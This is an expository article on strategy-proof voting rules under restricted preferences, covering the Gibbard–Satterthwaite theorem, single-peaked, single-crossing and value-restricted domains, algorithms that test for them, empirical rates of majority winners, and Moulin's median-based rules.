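# Strategy-proof voting rules when preferences are restricted

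## Voting rules, manipulation and the need for restricted preferences

A voting rule turns the rankings that a group of people submit into one collective choice. It is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking other than their true one. Such rules belong to social choice theory, which Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered in eighteenth-century France and Kenneth Arrow put into its modern form around 1950. The field's best-known result on manipulation, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, is that only dictatorship is strategy-proof if three or more outcomes can win and voters may have any preferences. Many researchers have since looked for patterns in people's preferences under which better rules are strategy-proof. Their results are relevant to choosing a rule for a committee or an electorate and, more recently,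 for combining people's views on how an AI system should behave.

### The basic terms

Suppose that voters must choose among three alternatives, a, b and c. Each voter has one of six possible strict rankings, and "a b c" stands for the ranking with a first and c last. A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each voter, so (a b c, b a c, c b a) is a profile for three voters. With three voters, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. A *domain* is a set of profiles, such as all 216 or only the 64 in which nobody ranks b last.

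A *voting rule* is a function that picks exactly one alternative for every profile in its domain. Plurality voting, which picks the alternative with the most first places, is a voting rule provided that it has a tie-break, here alphabetical order. At the profile above, each alternative has one first place, so a wins. A rule has *full range* if every alternative wins at some profile. Plurality has full range, but a majority vote between a and b does not, since c can never win. A rule is *dictatorial* if it always picks the favourite of one fixed voter. If the third voter is the dictator, c wins at the profile above, although both other voters prefer b to c.

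A *majority winner* is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head vote by a strict majority. At (a b c, b a c, c b a) the majority winner is b, because the second and third voters prefer it to a and the first and second prefer it to c. Some profiles have no majority winner. For example, at (a b c, b c a, c a b) majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. *Majority rule*, which picks the majority winner, therefore cannot have all 216 profiles as its domain. Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, regard them as the main source of paradoxes in voting.

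A rule is *strategy-proof* if no single voter can ever obtain an outcome they prefer by reporting a false ranking, where the true and reported profiles both lie in the domain. A single profile where a voter gains by lying is enough to violate this condition, however rarely that profile occurs. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a three-voter example in which plurality fails. One voter ranks a first, another ranks b first, and the third has the true ranking c b a. If the third voter is truthful, all three alternatives tie and a, that voter's worst alternative, wins by alphabetical tie-breaking. If the third voter puts b first instead, b wins. Dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator gets their favourite by telling the truth and no other voter's report affects the outcome.

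### A manipulation in numbers

The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. With three alternatives, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Suppose three voters rank a b c, two rank b c a, and one of the first three considers reporting a c b instead.

| Reports | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three a b c, two b c a (the truth) | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
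| Two a b c, one a c b, two b c a | 6 | 6 | 3 | a, by alphabetical tie-break |

The voter who moves b from second place to last takes one point from b, and that point decides the election in favour of a. This voter truly prefers a to b, so misreporting the ranking gives them a better outcome. The two supporters of b cannot counter this, because they already give b the most points they can and a the fewest.

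At each profile, three of the five voters rank a first, making it the majority winner. The Borda count can therefore fail to elect a majority winner when everyone votes honestly, and it is open to manipulation even if every profile that arises has a majority winner. Restricting preferences does not by itself make every rule strategy-proof. Majority rule would choose a at both profiles, so this voter would gain nothing by misreporting.

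It is disputed whether manipulation does harm. When supporters of a third candidate with no chance of winning switch to one of the two front-runners, the result may be the same as in a run-off. Conitzer and Walsh reply that a candidate most voters like can lose merely because each voter expects the others to vote for someone else, and that nobody can tell afterwards how much support the candidate had. Manipulation also gives well-informed voters more influence than the rest, and everyone spends effort on tactics.

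### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When there are at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, and the domain contains every profile of strict rankings, a voting rule with full range is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial. In Conitzer and Walsh's formulation, every rule under these conditions has at least one of three flaws: it is dictatorial, some alternative never wins, or some voter can manipulate it at some profile.

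Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short argument for the hard direction. He assumes unanimity, the condition that an alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows that a strategy-proof rule with full range satisfies this condition. Full range means that any alternative a wins at some profile. If the voters then switch one at a time to rankings with a on top, a keeps winning at each step, because otherwise the voter who just switched would do better to report the old ranking. So a still wins once everyone ranks it first.

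Now let a group be "decisive" if any alternative wins whenever all the group's members rank it first. By unanimity the whole electorate is decisive. Ninjbat shrinks this group until one voter remains, with the help of two lemmas:

- If every voter's favourite is either a or b, the winner is a or b.
- If a wins at even one profile where all members of a group rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, the group is decisive.

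Most of the second lemma follows from the same reasoning, which changes one voter's ranking at a time. If a member switches to another ranking with a on top, a must still win, because otherwise a member with the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. If an outsider, who ranked a last, switches to any other ranking, a must still win, because otherwise the outsider would have gained by misreporting. The group can therefore secure a at every profile. A further step, which uses a third alternative, extends this power from a to the other alternatives.

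The shrinking step starts with a profile in which one voter ranks a first and b last, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. By the first lemma, the winner is a or b. If it is a, the second lemma makes the lone voter a dictator. If it is b, the others form a decisive group with one member fewer, and the argument repeats within that group. From this round on, there are also outsiders, the voters no longer in the group. If a wins when one member and all the outsiders rank it first and the rest of the group ranks b first, the outsiders' support might explain the result. Ninjbat therefore moves the outsiders, one at a time, from a to a third alternative c, and shows that strategy-proofness keeps a as the winner throughout. At the end, the one member ranks a first, everyone else ranks it last, and a still wins, so that member is a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) has a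 related proof, in which the coalitions able to block an alternative form an ultrafilter, a family of groups that in a finite electorate always includes a group of one.

With two alternatives the argument fails because it needs a third. Under majority rule among three voters, any two form a decisive group. Suppose one of these two votes for a and the other for b, while the outsider votes for a. Then a wins, as before, but the outsider has no c to move to and can only switch to b, which makes b win. More directly, majority rule is strategy-proof here because a voter who prefers a can lie only by voting for b, and that vote can never help a. The same holds with a hundred alternatives if the rule allows only two of them to win, which is why the theorem needs full range.

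Restricting preferences is one of several ways to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Conitzer and Walsh review the others and find most of them limited. A rule may use lotteries, but Gibbard proved in 1977 that any such rule that is strategy-proof on all profiles chooses at random among rules in which at most one voter's report counts or at most two alternatives can win. A rule may also return a set of alternatives, but the theorem applies again if someone must then pick one winner from the set. A third approach relies on profitable lies being hard to compute. For plurality, the Borda count and many other rules, however, a fast algorithm finds such a lie for a voter who knows the other reports.

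### What a restriction removes

A manipulation involves two profiles that differ in one voter's ranking. If the domain excludes either profile, the manipulation no longer counts, so a rule that is manipulable on the full set of profiles may be strategy-proof on the smaller one. Some steps of the proof above also no longer work, because they use profiles that the restriction excludes.

How much a restriction helps depends on which profiles it removes. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, removed every profile in which all voters agree on the order of some pair of alternatives. With two voters, the only profiles left are those in which the two rankings are exact reverses of each other. No two of these profiles differ in only one voter's ranking, so every rule on this domain is vacuously strategy-proof. With three or more voters and at least three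 alternatives, Campbell and Kelly proved that any strategy-proof rule on this domain under which three or more alternatives can win is dictatorial.

They also found that adding profiles to a domain can make a strategy-proof, non-dictatorial rule with full range possible, so a domain's size is a poor guide to the rules it allows. In one example, there are an odd number of voters and three alternatives, x, y and z, and the profiles in which everyone ranks z first are put back into the domain. At those profiles z wins, and at all others the majority chooses between x and y. This rule has full range and no dictator, and it is strategy-proof. Where x wins, at least one voter prefers x to z, so nobody who would rather have z can bring about the unanimity that z requires. The same holds where y wins. On the smaller domain the rule loses full range, because z never wins there.

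Voters' actual preferences must also satisfy the restriction. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that violate it only forces voters whose preferences don't fit to misreport them.

Restrictions come in two forms. The first limits each voter's ranking separately. Each voter may hold any ranking on a permitted list, and the domain includes every combination, which makes it a product set. For example, the profiles in which none of three voters ranks b last form a product set of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles, since each voter can choose from the same four rankings. These rankings are single-peaked on the line a–b–c, meaning that a voter likes alternatives less as they get further from the voter's favourite in either direction. The second form limits the profile as a whole, for example by requiring a majority winner. Of the 216 profiles for three voters, 204 have a majority winner and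 12 contain a majority cycle. The 204 are not a product set, because every voter holds each of the six rankings in at least one of them, so a product set containing them would have to include all 216. Whether the third voter may hold c a b depends on the other two voters, since it creates a cycle if they hold a b c and b c a but not if they both hold a b c.

When the domain is a product set, an organiser can check each ballot by itself, and a false report from the permitted list never takes the profile outside the domain. When the restriction is on profiles, one voter's report can determine whether the whole profile is in the domain, and the voter may not know whether it will be. Elkind and colleagues note that even single-peakedness takes both forms. For a fixed line it gives a product set, but the set of all profiles that are single-peaked on some line or other is not a product set, and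 there a false report could change the line. Proofs are also harder without a product set, because changing one ranking at a time may produce a profile outside the domain. Campbell and Kelly had to construct indirect sequences of changes that stay inside it. They add that Aswal, Chatterji and Sen's (2003) general description of the domains that force dictatorship covers only product sets.

### Two meanings of "Condorcet domain"

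The term "Condorcet domain" has two meanings in the literature. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, use it for the set of all profiles that have a majority winner. Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, use it for a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when every voter's ranking belongs to the set, however many voters there are. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) uses the second meaning. Peter Fishburn called such a set an acyclic set.

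The four rankings that do not place b last form a Condorcet domain in Puppe and Slinko's sense. All six rankings together do not, because three voters who hold a b c, b c a and c a b produce a cycle. Puppe and Slinko list the absence of this pattern, for every three alternatives, among several equivalent tests for a Condorcet domain. When the number of voters is odd, every profile built from a Condorcet domain in their sense has a majority winner, so it belongs to the Condorcet domain of Brandt and colleagues. The converse fails because the 204 profiles with a majority winner together use all six rankings. Below, "Condorcet domain" always means Brandt and colleagues' set of profiles.

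### What a characterisation theorem adds

A proof that majority rule is strategy-proof on some domain shows that one rule works, while a characterisation theorem identifies all the rules that satisfy a list of conditions. The standard example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on two alternatives. May required a rule to accept every profile, to treat voters equally (anonymity), to treat alternatives equally (neutrality), and to respond positively when a voter moves towards an alternative. Majority voting is the only rule that meets all four conditions, so any other rule must break at least one. For example, unequal weights break anonymity, and a two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo breaks neutrality.

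A proof that one voting rule is strategy-proof establishes much less than a result covering every rule, because there are so many rules. With three voters and three alternatives, a rule assigns one of three winners to each of 216 profiles, so there are 3²¹⁶ rules, or about 10¹⁰³. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers all of them. Campbell and Kelly have a counterpart for the Condorcet domain when the number of voters is odd. On that domain, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule with full range and no dictator.

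Such uniqueness holds for a particular domain and may disappear on a smaller one, where fewer manipulations are possible. On the 64 profiles in which nobody ranks b last, an alternative to majority rule is to pick whichever of the voters' favourites is furthest left on the line a–b–c. This rule also has full range and no dictator, and it is strategy-proof because a voter whose favourite is further right can only move the result further left, away from what they want.

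## Testing which restriction the preferences satisfy

Anyone choosing a strategy-proof rule must first decide what they can assume about the voters' preferences. The literature mostly uses three assumptions: single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black introduced in 1948; value restriction, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1966; and single-crossing preferences, which economists used in the 1970s to model income taxes. Each guarantees a majority winner when the number of voters is odd, and a computer can quickly check whether a set of ballots satisfies it. Real ballots seldom satisfy any of the three, but in large collections of political ballots, nearly every election still has a majority winner.

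### The three conditions

A ranking is *single-peaked* on a line if alternatives get worse the further they are from the favourite on either side. The test is that, among any three alternatives on the line, the voter never ranks the middle one below both of the others. Elkind and colleagues call a violation a valley, and prove that a ranking has no valleys exactly when the voter's top two alternatives, top three and so on each form an unbroken stretch of the line. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Black had numerical choices in mind, such as a tax rate. A politician whose favourite rate is 20% is much more likely to prefer 40% to 70% than the reverse.

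Preferences are *single-crossing* if the voters, rather than the alternatives, can be ordered so that for every pair of alternatives x and y, all the voters who prefer x are on one side of all the voters who prefer y. The usual example is an order by income. If someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone with a lower income should too, since they gain more from redistribution.

Ballots satisfy *value restriction* if every set of three alternatives contains one that no ballot ranks first among the three, one that no ballot ranks between the other two, or one that no ballot ranks last among the three.

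The four rankings that do not place b last (a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a) meet all three conditions. They are single-peaked on the line a–b–c, and they satisfy Sen's condition because none ranks b last. They are also single-crossing because, in the order listed, each ranking turns into the next by a single swap (a with b, then a with c, then b with c), and no pair swaps back.

Every single-peaked profile is value-restricted, because among any three alternatives, no voter ranks the one in the middle of the line last. Every single-crossing profile is value-restricted too. Puppe and Slinko note that value restriction fails only if, for some three alternatives, there are voters who rank them a b c, b c a and c a b. If three such voters were in a single-crossing order, the middle voter would have to agree with the other two wherever those two agree. But the voters with a b c and b c a both prefer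 b to c, and the voter with c a b does not, so that voter cannot be in the middle. The same argument rules out the other two.

Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. The rankings a b c, c a b and c b a are single-crossing in that order, but they are not single-peaked on any line, because each alternative comes last once and the middle alternative on a line can never come last. Conversely, the rankings a b c d, a b d c, b a c d and b a d c are all single-peaked on the line c–b–a–d, but they are not single-crossing in any order. The first and second voters, who prefer a to b, would have to be the first two or the last two in the order, and so would the first and third, who prefer c to d. Two different pairs cannot occupy the same end, and the first voter cannot be at both ends.

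Elkind and colleagues compare how many different rankings a profile can contain under each condition:

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 | 45 |

With m alternatives on a fixed line, there are 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings, because a voter's last choice must be one of the two ends of the line, the second-to-last must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left. A single-crossing profile contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, because each pair of alternatives can switch order only once along the ordering of voters, and each new ranking requires at least one pair to switch. All three conditions exclude most rankings once there are more than a handful of alternatives.

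### Why an odd electorate has a majority winner

Black used the median voter to show that a majority winner exists when preferences are single-peaked. If the voters are ordered from left to right by their favourites, the winner is c, the favourite of the middle voter. The middle voter and everyone to their right prefer c to any alternative on its left, and they are a majority. By symmetry, a majority also prefers c to any alternative on its right.

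When preferences are single-crossing, the middle voter's whole ranking is the majority's ranking. For any two alternatives, everyone on at least one side of the middle voter shares that voter's preference, and together they again form a majority. Single-peaked profiles do not always have this property. If three voters rank a b c d, b c d a and c b a d, majorities put the alternatives in the order b c a d, which is none of the voters' rankings.

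Sen's condition, value restriction, requires a different argument because it doesn't provide a line or a middle voter. Suppose that majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so someone prefers both a to b and b to c, and therefore ranks them a b c. Similarly, someone ranks them b c a and someone else c a b. Each alternative comes first, second and last across these three ballots, which violates value restriction. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so any longer majority cycle would contain a cycle of three. There are therefore no majority cycles, and some alternative must beat all the others.

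No restriction on the list of permitted rankings that is weaker than Sen's condition rules out cycles for every odd number of voters. If a list violates Sen's condition, it contains the pattern a b c, b c a, c a b for some three alternatives, and any odd number of voters from three upwards can be split among these rankings to create a cycle. With seven voters, for example, three may hold a b c, three b c a and one c a b. When the number of voters is even, all three conditions still rule out cycles, but the best alternatives may tie.

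### The tests, step by step

Brandt and colleagues define the majority margin of x over y as the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. An alternative is the majority winner if its margin over every other alternative is positive. One way to look for a majority winner is to compute the margin for every pair. A shorter way is to compare the alternatives one after another, keeping the winner of each contest as the champion. After a tie, both alternatives are dropped and the next one becomes the champion. An alternative that loses or ties a contest cannot be a majority winner, so only the last champion needs to be compared with the alternatives it has not yet met.

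Recognising single-peaked ballots takes more work when nobody knows the line in advance. John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published the first algorithm in 1986. Elkind and colleagues present a faster one, descended from work by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, that builds the line from the outside inwards:

1. List every alternative that at least one voter ranks last. If there are three or more, no line fits. One of the three would have to lie between the other two, and the voter who ranks it last would have a valley there.
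2. If there are two, put one at each end of the line. If there is only one, put it at the left end, delete it from all ballots and return to step 1.
3. Delete the alternatives already placed and see which ones now come last. Suppose that x is one of them, and that the innermost alternatives placed so far are l on the left and r on the right. If a voter ranks r above x and x above l, and likes some other remaining alternative better than x, then x must go next to l. Next to r, it would form a valley between that voter's favourite and r. If a voter has l above x and x above r, then x must go next to r.
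4. Stop if two ballots push x to opposite sides, or if two alternatives need the same place. Otherwise repeat step 3 until the line is full.

In the survey's example, three voters rank the alternatives e d b c a, e d c b a and d e c a b. Each voter ranks either a or b last, so a and b form the two ends. Among c, d and e, everyone ranks c last. The first voter's favourite is e, and this voter ranks b above c and c above a, so c must go next to a. The other two can go in either order, so both a–c–d–e–b and a–c–e–d–b work.

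As this example shows, ballots do not always determine a single line. Elkind and colleagues show that whenever all voters place the same group of alternatives on top, here d and e, one can reverse that part of the line, and that such reversals produce every line that fits. The majority winner is the same on all of them. But a rule that picks the leftmost favourite may give different results on different lines, so an organiser who wants such a rule has to choose the line beforehand.

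On the ballots a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a, the procedure finds c and a in last place, puts them at the ends and places b in the middle. If a fifth voter reports c a b, each of the three alternatives comes last on some ballot, and the procedure stops at step 1. With four alternatives, ballots can pass step 1 and still fail. On the ballots a b c d and d b c a, only d and a come last, so they go at the ends. But b must be next to a because they are the first voter's top two, and next to d because they are the second voter's top two, which leaves no place for c. Elkind and colleagues prove that whenever the procedure fails, the ballots contain either three alternatives that are each ranked below the other two by some voter, or four alternatives that conflict as in this example.

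Ballots are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for any three of them, the number of pairs of alternatives on which the outer two disagree equals the sum of the middle voter's disagreements with each. The survey's algorithm picks two voters with different rankings, places every voter according to their disagreements with these two, and then checks the sums along the resulting order. The ballots a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a pass, and they disagree with the first of them on 0, 1, 2 and 3 pairs. The ballots a b c, b c a and c a b fail in every order because any two of them disagree on two pairs, and 2 + 2 is not 2.

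Value restriction is the simplest to check by hand. For each group of three alternatives, you can draw a grid with a row for each alternative and a column for each place (first, second and third), then mark the place each alternative takes within the group on each ballot. The group passes if at least one cell stays empty.

The five ballots that include c a b fill all nine cells, so they fail all of these tests. Yet they have a majority winner, since b beats both a and c by three votes to two. If the voters with b a c and c b a abstain, the other three ballots produce a majority cycle. The head-to-head result depends on how many voters hold each ranking, so it applies only to the profile tested, whereas Sen's condition depends only on which rankings appear.

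### Single-peakedness and manipulation

These tests compare rankings and do not involve the voting rule. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) instead defines single-peakedness by what voters could gain from lying. It also allows the alternatives to form a tree, a network without loops, of which a line is the simplest case. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if alternatives get worse along every path that leads away from the favourite.

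Each endpoint of the tree has an *extreme rule*, which chooses the point nearest to that endpoint in the smallest connected part of the tree that contains every voter's reported favourite. On a line, the two extreme rules pick the leftmost and the rightmost favourite. The theorem is that, when each alternative comes first in at least one permitted ranking, all the extreme rules of a tree are strategy-proof if and only if every permitted ranking is single-peaked on that tree.

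Moulin's 1980 work on single-peaked preferences already implied that the leftmost and rightmost rules are strategy-proof on a line. The new half of the result is the converse, that if both rules are strategy-proof, the preferences must be single-peaked on that line. The proof constructs a manipulation for any ranking that is not single-peaked. Suppose that the line is a–b–c, one voter truly ranks c first, a second and b last, and all the others have b as their favourite. The leftmost rule picks b, this voter's worst outcome. The voter can change the outcome to a by reporting a ranking with a on top.

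Both extreme rules are necessary for the theorem. If the stray ranking is a c b, a voter with this ranking can't manipulate the leftmost rule, because a truthful report always gives a. The same voter can manipulate the rightmost rule when everyone else's favourite is b, because a truthful report gives b and a report with c on top gives c, which the voter prefers. So a single unsuitable ranking on the list makes at least one of the two rules manipulable, but the other may remain strategy-proof.

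The theorem concerns which preferences voters may have, so it cannot be applied directly to a set of ballots. Its construction also requires all the other voters to have the same favourite, and the theorem does not show how often a ranking that violates the restriction would let a voter gain by lying. Single-peakedness guarantees less on trees that are not lines. Elkind and colleagues note that with an odd number of voters there is still a majority winner, but the alternatives below it may form a majority cycle.

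### How often elections have a majority winner

As a benchmark, suppose that each voter independently draws one of the six rankings of a, b and c with equal probability. In a large electorate, a beats each of b and c with probability one half. These two events tend to occur together, because a ballot with a on top helps a in both contests, a ballot with a at the bottom hurts it in both, and only a ballot with a in the middle helps it in one and hurts it in the other. The correlation between the two margins is 1/3, so the formula for two correlated normal variables gives a probability of 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%, that a wins both. The same holds for b and c, so 91.2% of elections have a majority winner and 8.8% do not.

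Majority winners become rarer in random elections as the number of alternatives grows. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites Fishburn's result that with seven alternatives the probability of a majority winner is at least 63%. But actual voters' rankings are not random, and critics have long argued that this model makes majority winners look rarer than they are. The same paper quotes William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley's conclusion from 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

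Larger collections of ballots have since become available. *BallotRank* (2026) covers ranked-choice elections across the United States and polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can organise a vote. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) uses ranked ballots from real elections, most of which were for several seats. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) assembled rankings mainly from outside politics. They treat each week's boxing ranking, each lap of a Formula 1 race or each indicator of a city's quality of life as a voter. For comparison, *Map of Elections* (2024) counts majority winners in elections generated from a wide range of statistical models.

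| Source | Elections | Share with a majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| *BallotRank*, US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* | 1,171 | 98.9% |
| *BallotRank*, online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, sports, charts and indicators | 6,000 | 86% |
| *Map of Elections*, simulated | 480 | 55% |

In public elections the exceptions are few, two in the first row and thirteen in the second. The online polls differ from public elections in the size of the electorate and the number of options, and more than a quarter of them have no majority winner. That figure includes ties for the lead as well as cycles. Boehmer and Schaar separate the two. They drew 30 voters and 15 candidates for each of their elections. In 8% of these elections, some candidate is unbeaten but tied with another, and in about another 6%, every candidate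 loses to someone.

The averages also hide large differences between settings. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, about 96% of elections have a majority winner where the voters' rankings are similar, as in boxing and tennis. Only 37% have one where the "voters" are indicators of the quality of life in cities, which sometimes rank the cities in opposite orders. A committee that compares options on unrelated criteria may be more like the city data than like a mayoral race, so the 99.6% figure for American elections is a poor guide to how often it will have a majority winner.

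### How close ballots come to a line

Of Boehmer and Schaar's 6,000 elections, only 1.3% are exactly single-peaked and 2.3% are single-crossing. Of the 79 single-peaked ones, 77 come from boxing rankings, which barely change from week to week, so their structure comes from near-agreement between the rankings rather than from a left-right ordering of the candidates. Earlier studies they cite found even less structure. Nicholas Mattei found that 0.03% of elections with three or four candidates, built from Netflix film ratings, were single-peaked. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no sign of such restrictions in the American Psychological Association's five-candidate presidential elections.

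Exact single-peakedness is rare partly because a single ballot can violate it. If one voter in a hundred ranks the middle candidate last, an electorate of 500 has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one such voter. Researchers therefore measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked. The voter-deletion distance is the smallest number of voters whose removal makes the profile single-peaked, and the candidate-deletion distance is the equivalent number of candidates. Another measure is the smallest number of lines needed for every ballot to be single-peaked on at least one of them.

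A small voter-deletion distance is nearly as good as exact single-peakedness for guaranteeing a majority winner, provided that the winner's margins are large enough. Suppose that removing k voters leaves a single-peaked group whose majority winner beats every other alternative by more than k votes. Putting the k voters back can change each margin by at most k, so the winner stays the same. In the example with five ballots, removing c a b leaves b ahead of both a and c by three votes to one, and returning one voter cannot overturn that margin of two.

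In practice, elections are often far from single-peaked. In three quarters of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, one would have to remove about 18 or more of the 30 voters to make the rest single-peaked, and in half of them about 23 or more. Deleting candidates works little better, since only 28% of the elections become single-peaked with six or fewer of the 15 candidates removed. Boehmer and Schaar also report that Xin Sui and colleagues studied two contests from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and over 10,000 votes. Making either contest single-peaked would require removing more than 95% of the voters. Fitting every ballot took more than 36 lines in one contest and more than 263 in the other. Single-peakedness is a strict condition, since a line through nine candidates permits only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings.

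Sui and colleagues fitted more voters by using two lines, for instance one for economic and one for social policy. Each voter must then rank an alternative above any other that lies further from the voter's favourite in the same direction on both lines. Between 47% and 65% of voters fit this looser pattern. But Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four alternatives fits it, including the majority cycle among a, b and c. With three lines, every profile with up to 16 alternatives fits. A good fit with two lines is therefore weak evidence of structure and does not guarantee a majority winner.

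So majority winners are common even in elections that are far from single-peaked. Value restriction, which Boehmer and Schaar found quite often, may partly explain this. At least in public elections, someone choosing a rule has far more evidence for assuming that a majority winner exists than for assuming that preferences are single-peaked along a line. Assuming a line is still reasonable if the options are amounts of one thing, such as a budget or a tax rate, but that assumption relies on Black's argument about how people judge quantities, which these collections hardly test.

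### Reported preferences and future elections

All these figures describe ballots, which voters may have filled in strategically. Suppose that three voters truly rank a b c, b c a and c a b, which gives a majority cycle, and that the third expects b to win. By reporting a c b, this voter makes a the majority winner. The reported rankings are even value-restricted, since a never comes second. Ballots can also show a cycle when the true rankings have none. If the true rankings are a b c, b a c and c a b, then a is the majority winner, but the second voter can create a cycle by reporting b c a, in the hope that the tie-break favours b.

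*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes in each round, was resistant to strategic voting in practice. If misreporting preferences would seldom have helped voters, their ballots are more likely to be honest, though we can't tell from a ballot alone whether the voter was sincere.

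Even honest ballots describe only past elections. A claim that majority rule is strategy-proof covers every profile in the domain, but past elections cannot show that the next profile will belong to it. A majority winner can disappear even if preferences stay the same. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a b c, b c a and c a b. If only a and b stand, a wins by two votes to one. If c also stands in the next election, there is no majority winner.

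## Choosing a rule when the options lie on a line

When the options are amounts of one thing, such as a budget or a tax rate, and voters have single-peaked preferences, a large family of voting rules is strategy-proof. The best known picks the median of the voters' favourite amounts. Hervé Moulin described the whole family in 1980. Other assumptions about preferences allow more rules, different rules or, in some cases, only dictatorship.

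### The median and the mean

Suppose five council members must set a budget between 0 and 100, and their favourite amounts are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The median is 30. The member who wants 60 would like a larger budget, but any report of 30 or more leaves the median at 30, and any report below 30 lowers it. Similarly, the members who want 10 and 20 can only raise the median by misreporting, and the member who wants 30 already has their favourite amount. In general, a misreport either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the voter's favourite on the same side. A voter with single-peaked preferences never gains from that, so the median is strategy-proof.

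The mean of the five favourites is 42. If the member who wants 60 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 50. Both results are below 60 and 50 is nearer, so any single-peaked voter with a favourite of 60 prefers it, and this member gains by lying. The members who want less can exaggerate too. If the three lower members report 0 and the two upper members report 100, the mean is 40, and nobody can gain by changing their report because everyone has already exaggerated as far as the scale allows.

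### Moulin's theorems

Suppose there are n voters, each of whom may have any single-peaked preferences on the line. A rule is efficient if no other option is ever better for every voter than the winner. Moulin showed that the strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient rules are those that add n − 1 fixed points to the n reported favourites and pick the median of these 2n − 1 numbers. Kim Border and James Jordan later interpreted the fixed points as the favourites of "phantom" voters, whose reports never change. Moulin worked with the whole real line. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) proved the theorem for any set of at least two points on the line, so it also applies to a choice from a short list of tax rates.

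With five voters there are four fixed points. The table applies several choices to the council's favourites.

| Fixed points | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Picks the lowest favourite |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 | Picks the second-lowest favourite |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | Picks the second-highest favourite |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | Stays at 40 unless all favourites lie on one side of it |
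| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Requires more support for higher results |

A fixed point affects the result in the same way as a voter's report, and it stays the same whatever the voters report. The argument for the ordinary median therefore applies to every row.

If the organiser drops efficiency but keeps anonymity, the rules use n + 1 fixed points instead of n − 1, and the lowest and highest points act as a floor and a ceiling. With the six points 25, 25, 25, 75, 75 and 75, the council gets its ordinary median of 30, but if all five members wanted 10, the result would be 25. This is inefficient, though the organiser may want it if the law sets a minimum.

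Without anonymity, a rule needs a number a_S for every group S of voters, including the empty group and the whole electorate. These numbers may not rise as a group gains members. The result is

min over all groups S of max(a_S, favourites of the members of S).

Take two voters on the scale from 0 to 100, with a_S equal to 100 for the empty group, 20 for the first voter alone, 70 for the second voter alone and 0 for both together. If the first wants 50 and the second wants 90, the four maxima are 100, 50, 90 and 90, so the result is 50. If they swap favourites, the maxima are 100, 90, 70 and 90, so the result is 70. The first voter has more influence in both cases. If a_S were 0 for the first voter alone and 100 for the second alone, the first voter would be a dictator.

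All these rules are also group-strategy-proof. A group whose members all want a higher result cannot raise it together, and a group with members on both sides of the result cannot move it without making some of them worse off.

### Why there are no other rules

Weymark's proof adds one voter at a time. With a single voter, the rule must offer an interval of possible results and pick the voter's best point in it. That point is the median of the voter's favourite and the two ends of the interval, which are the n + 1 = 2 fixed points. With more voters, each voter still has an interval, but the other voters' reports determine its ends. In the council, the reports 10, 20, 30 and 90 leave the remaining member the interval from 20 to 30, so this member, who wants 60, gets 30.

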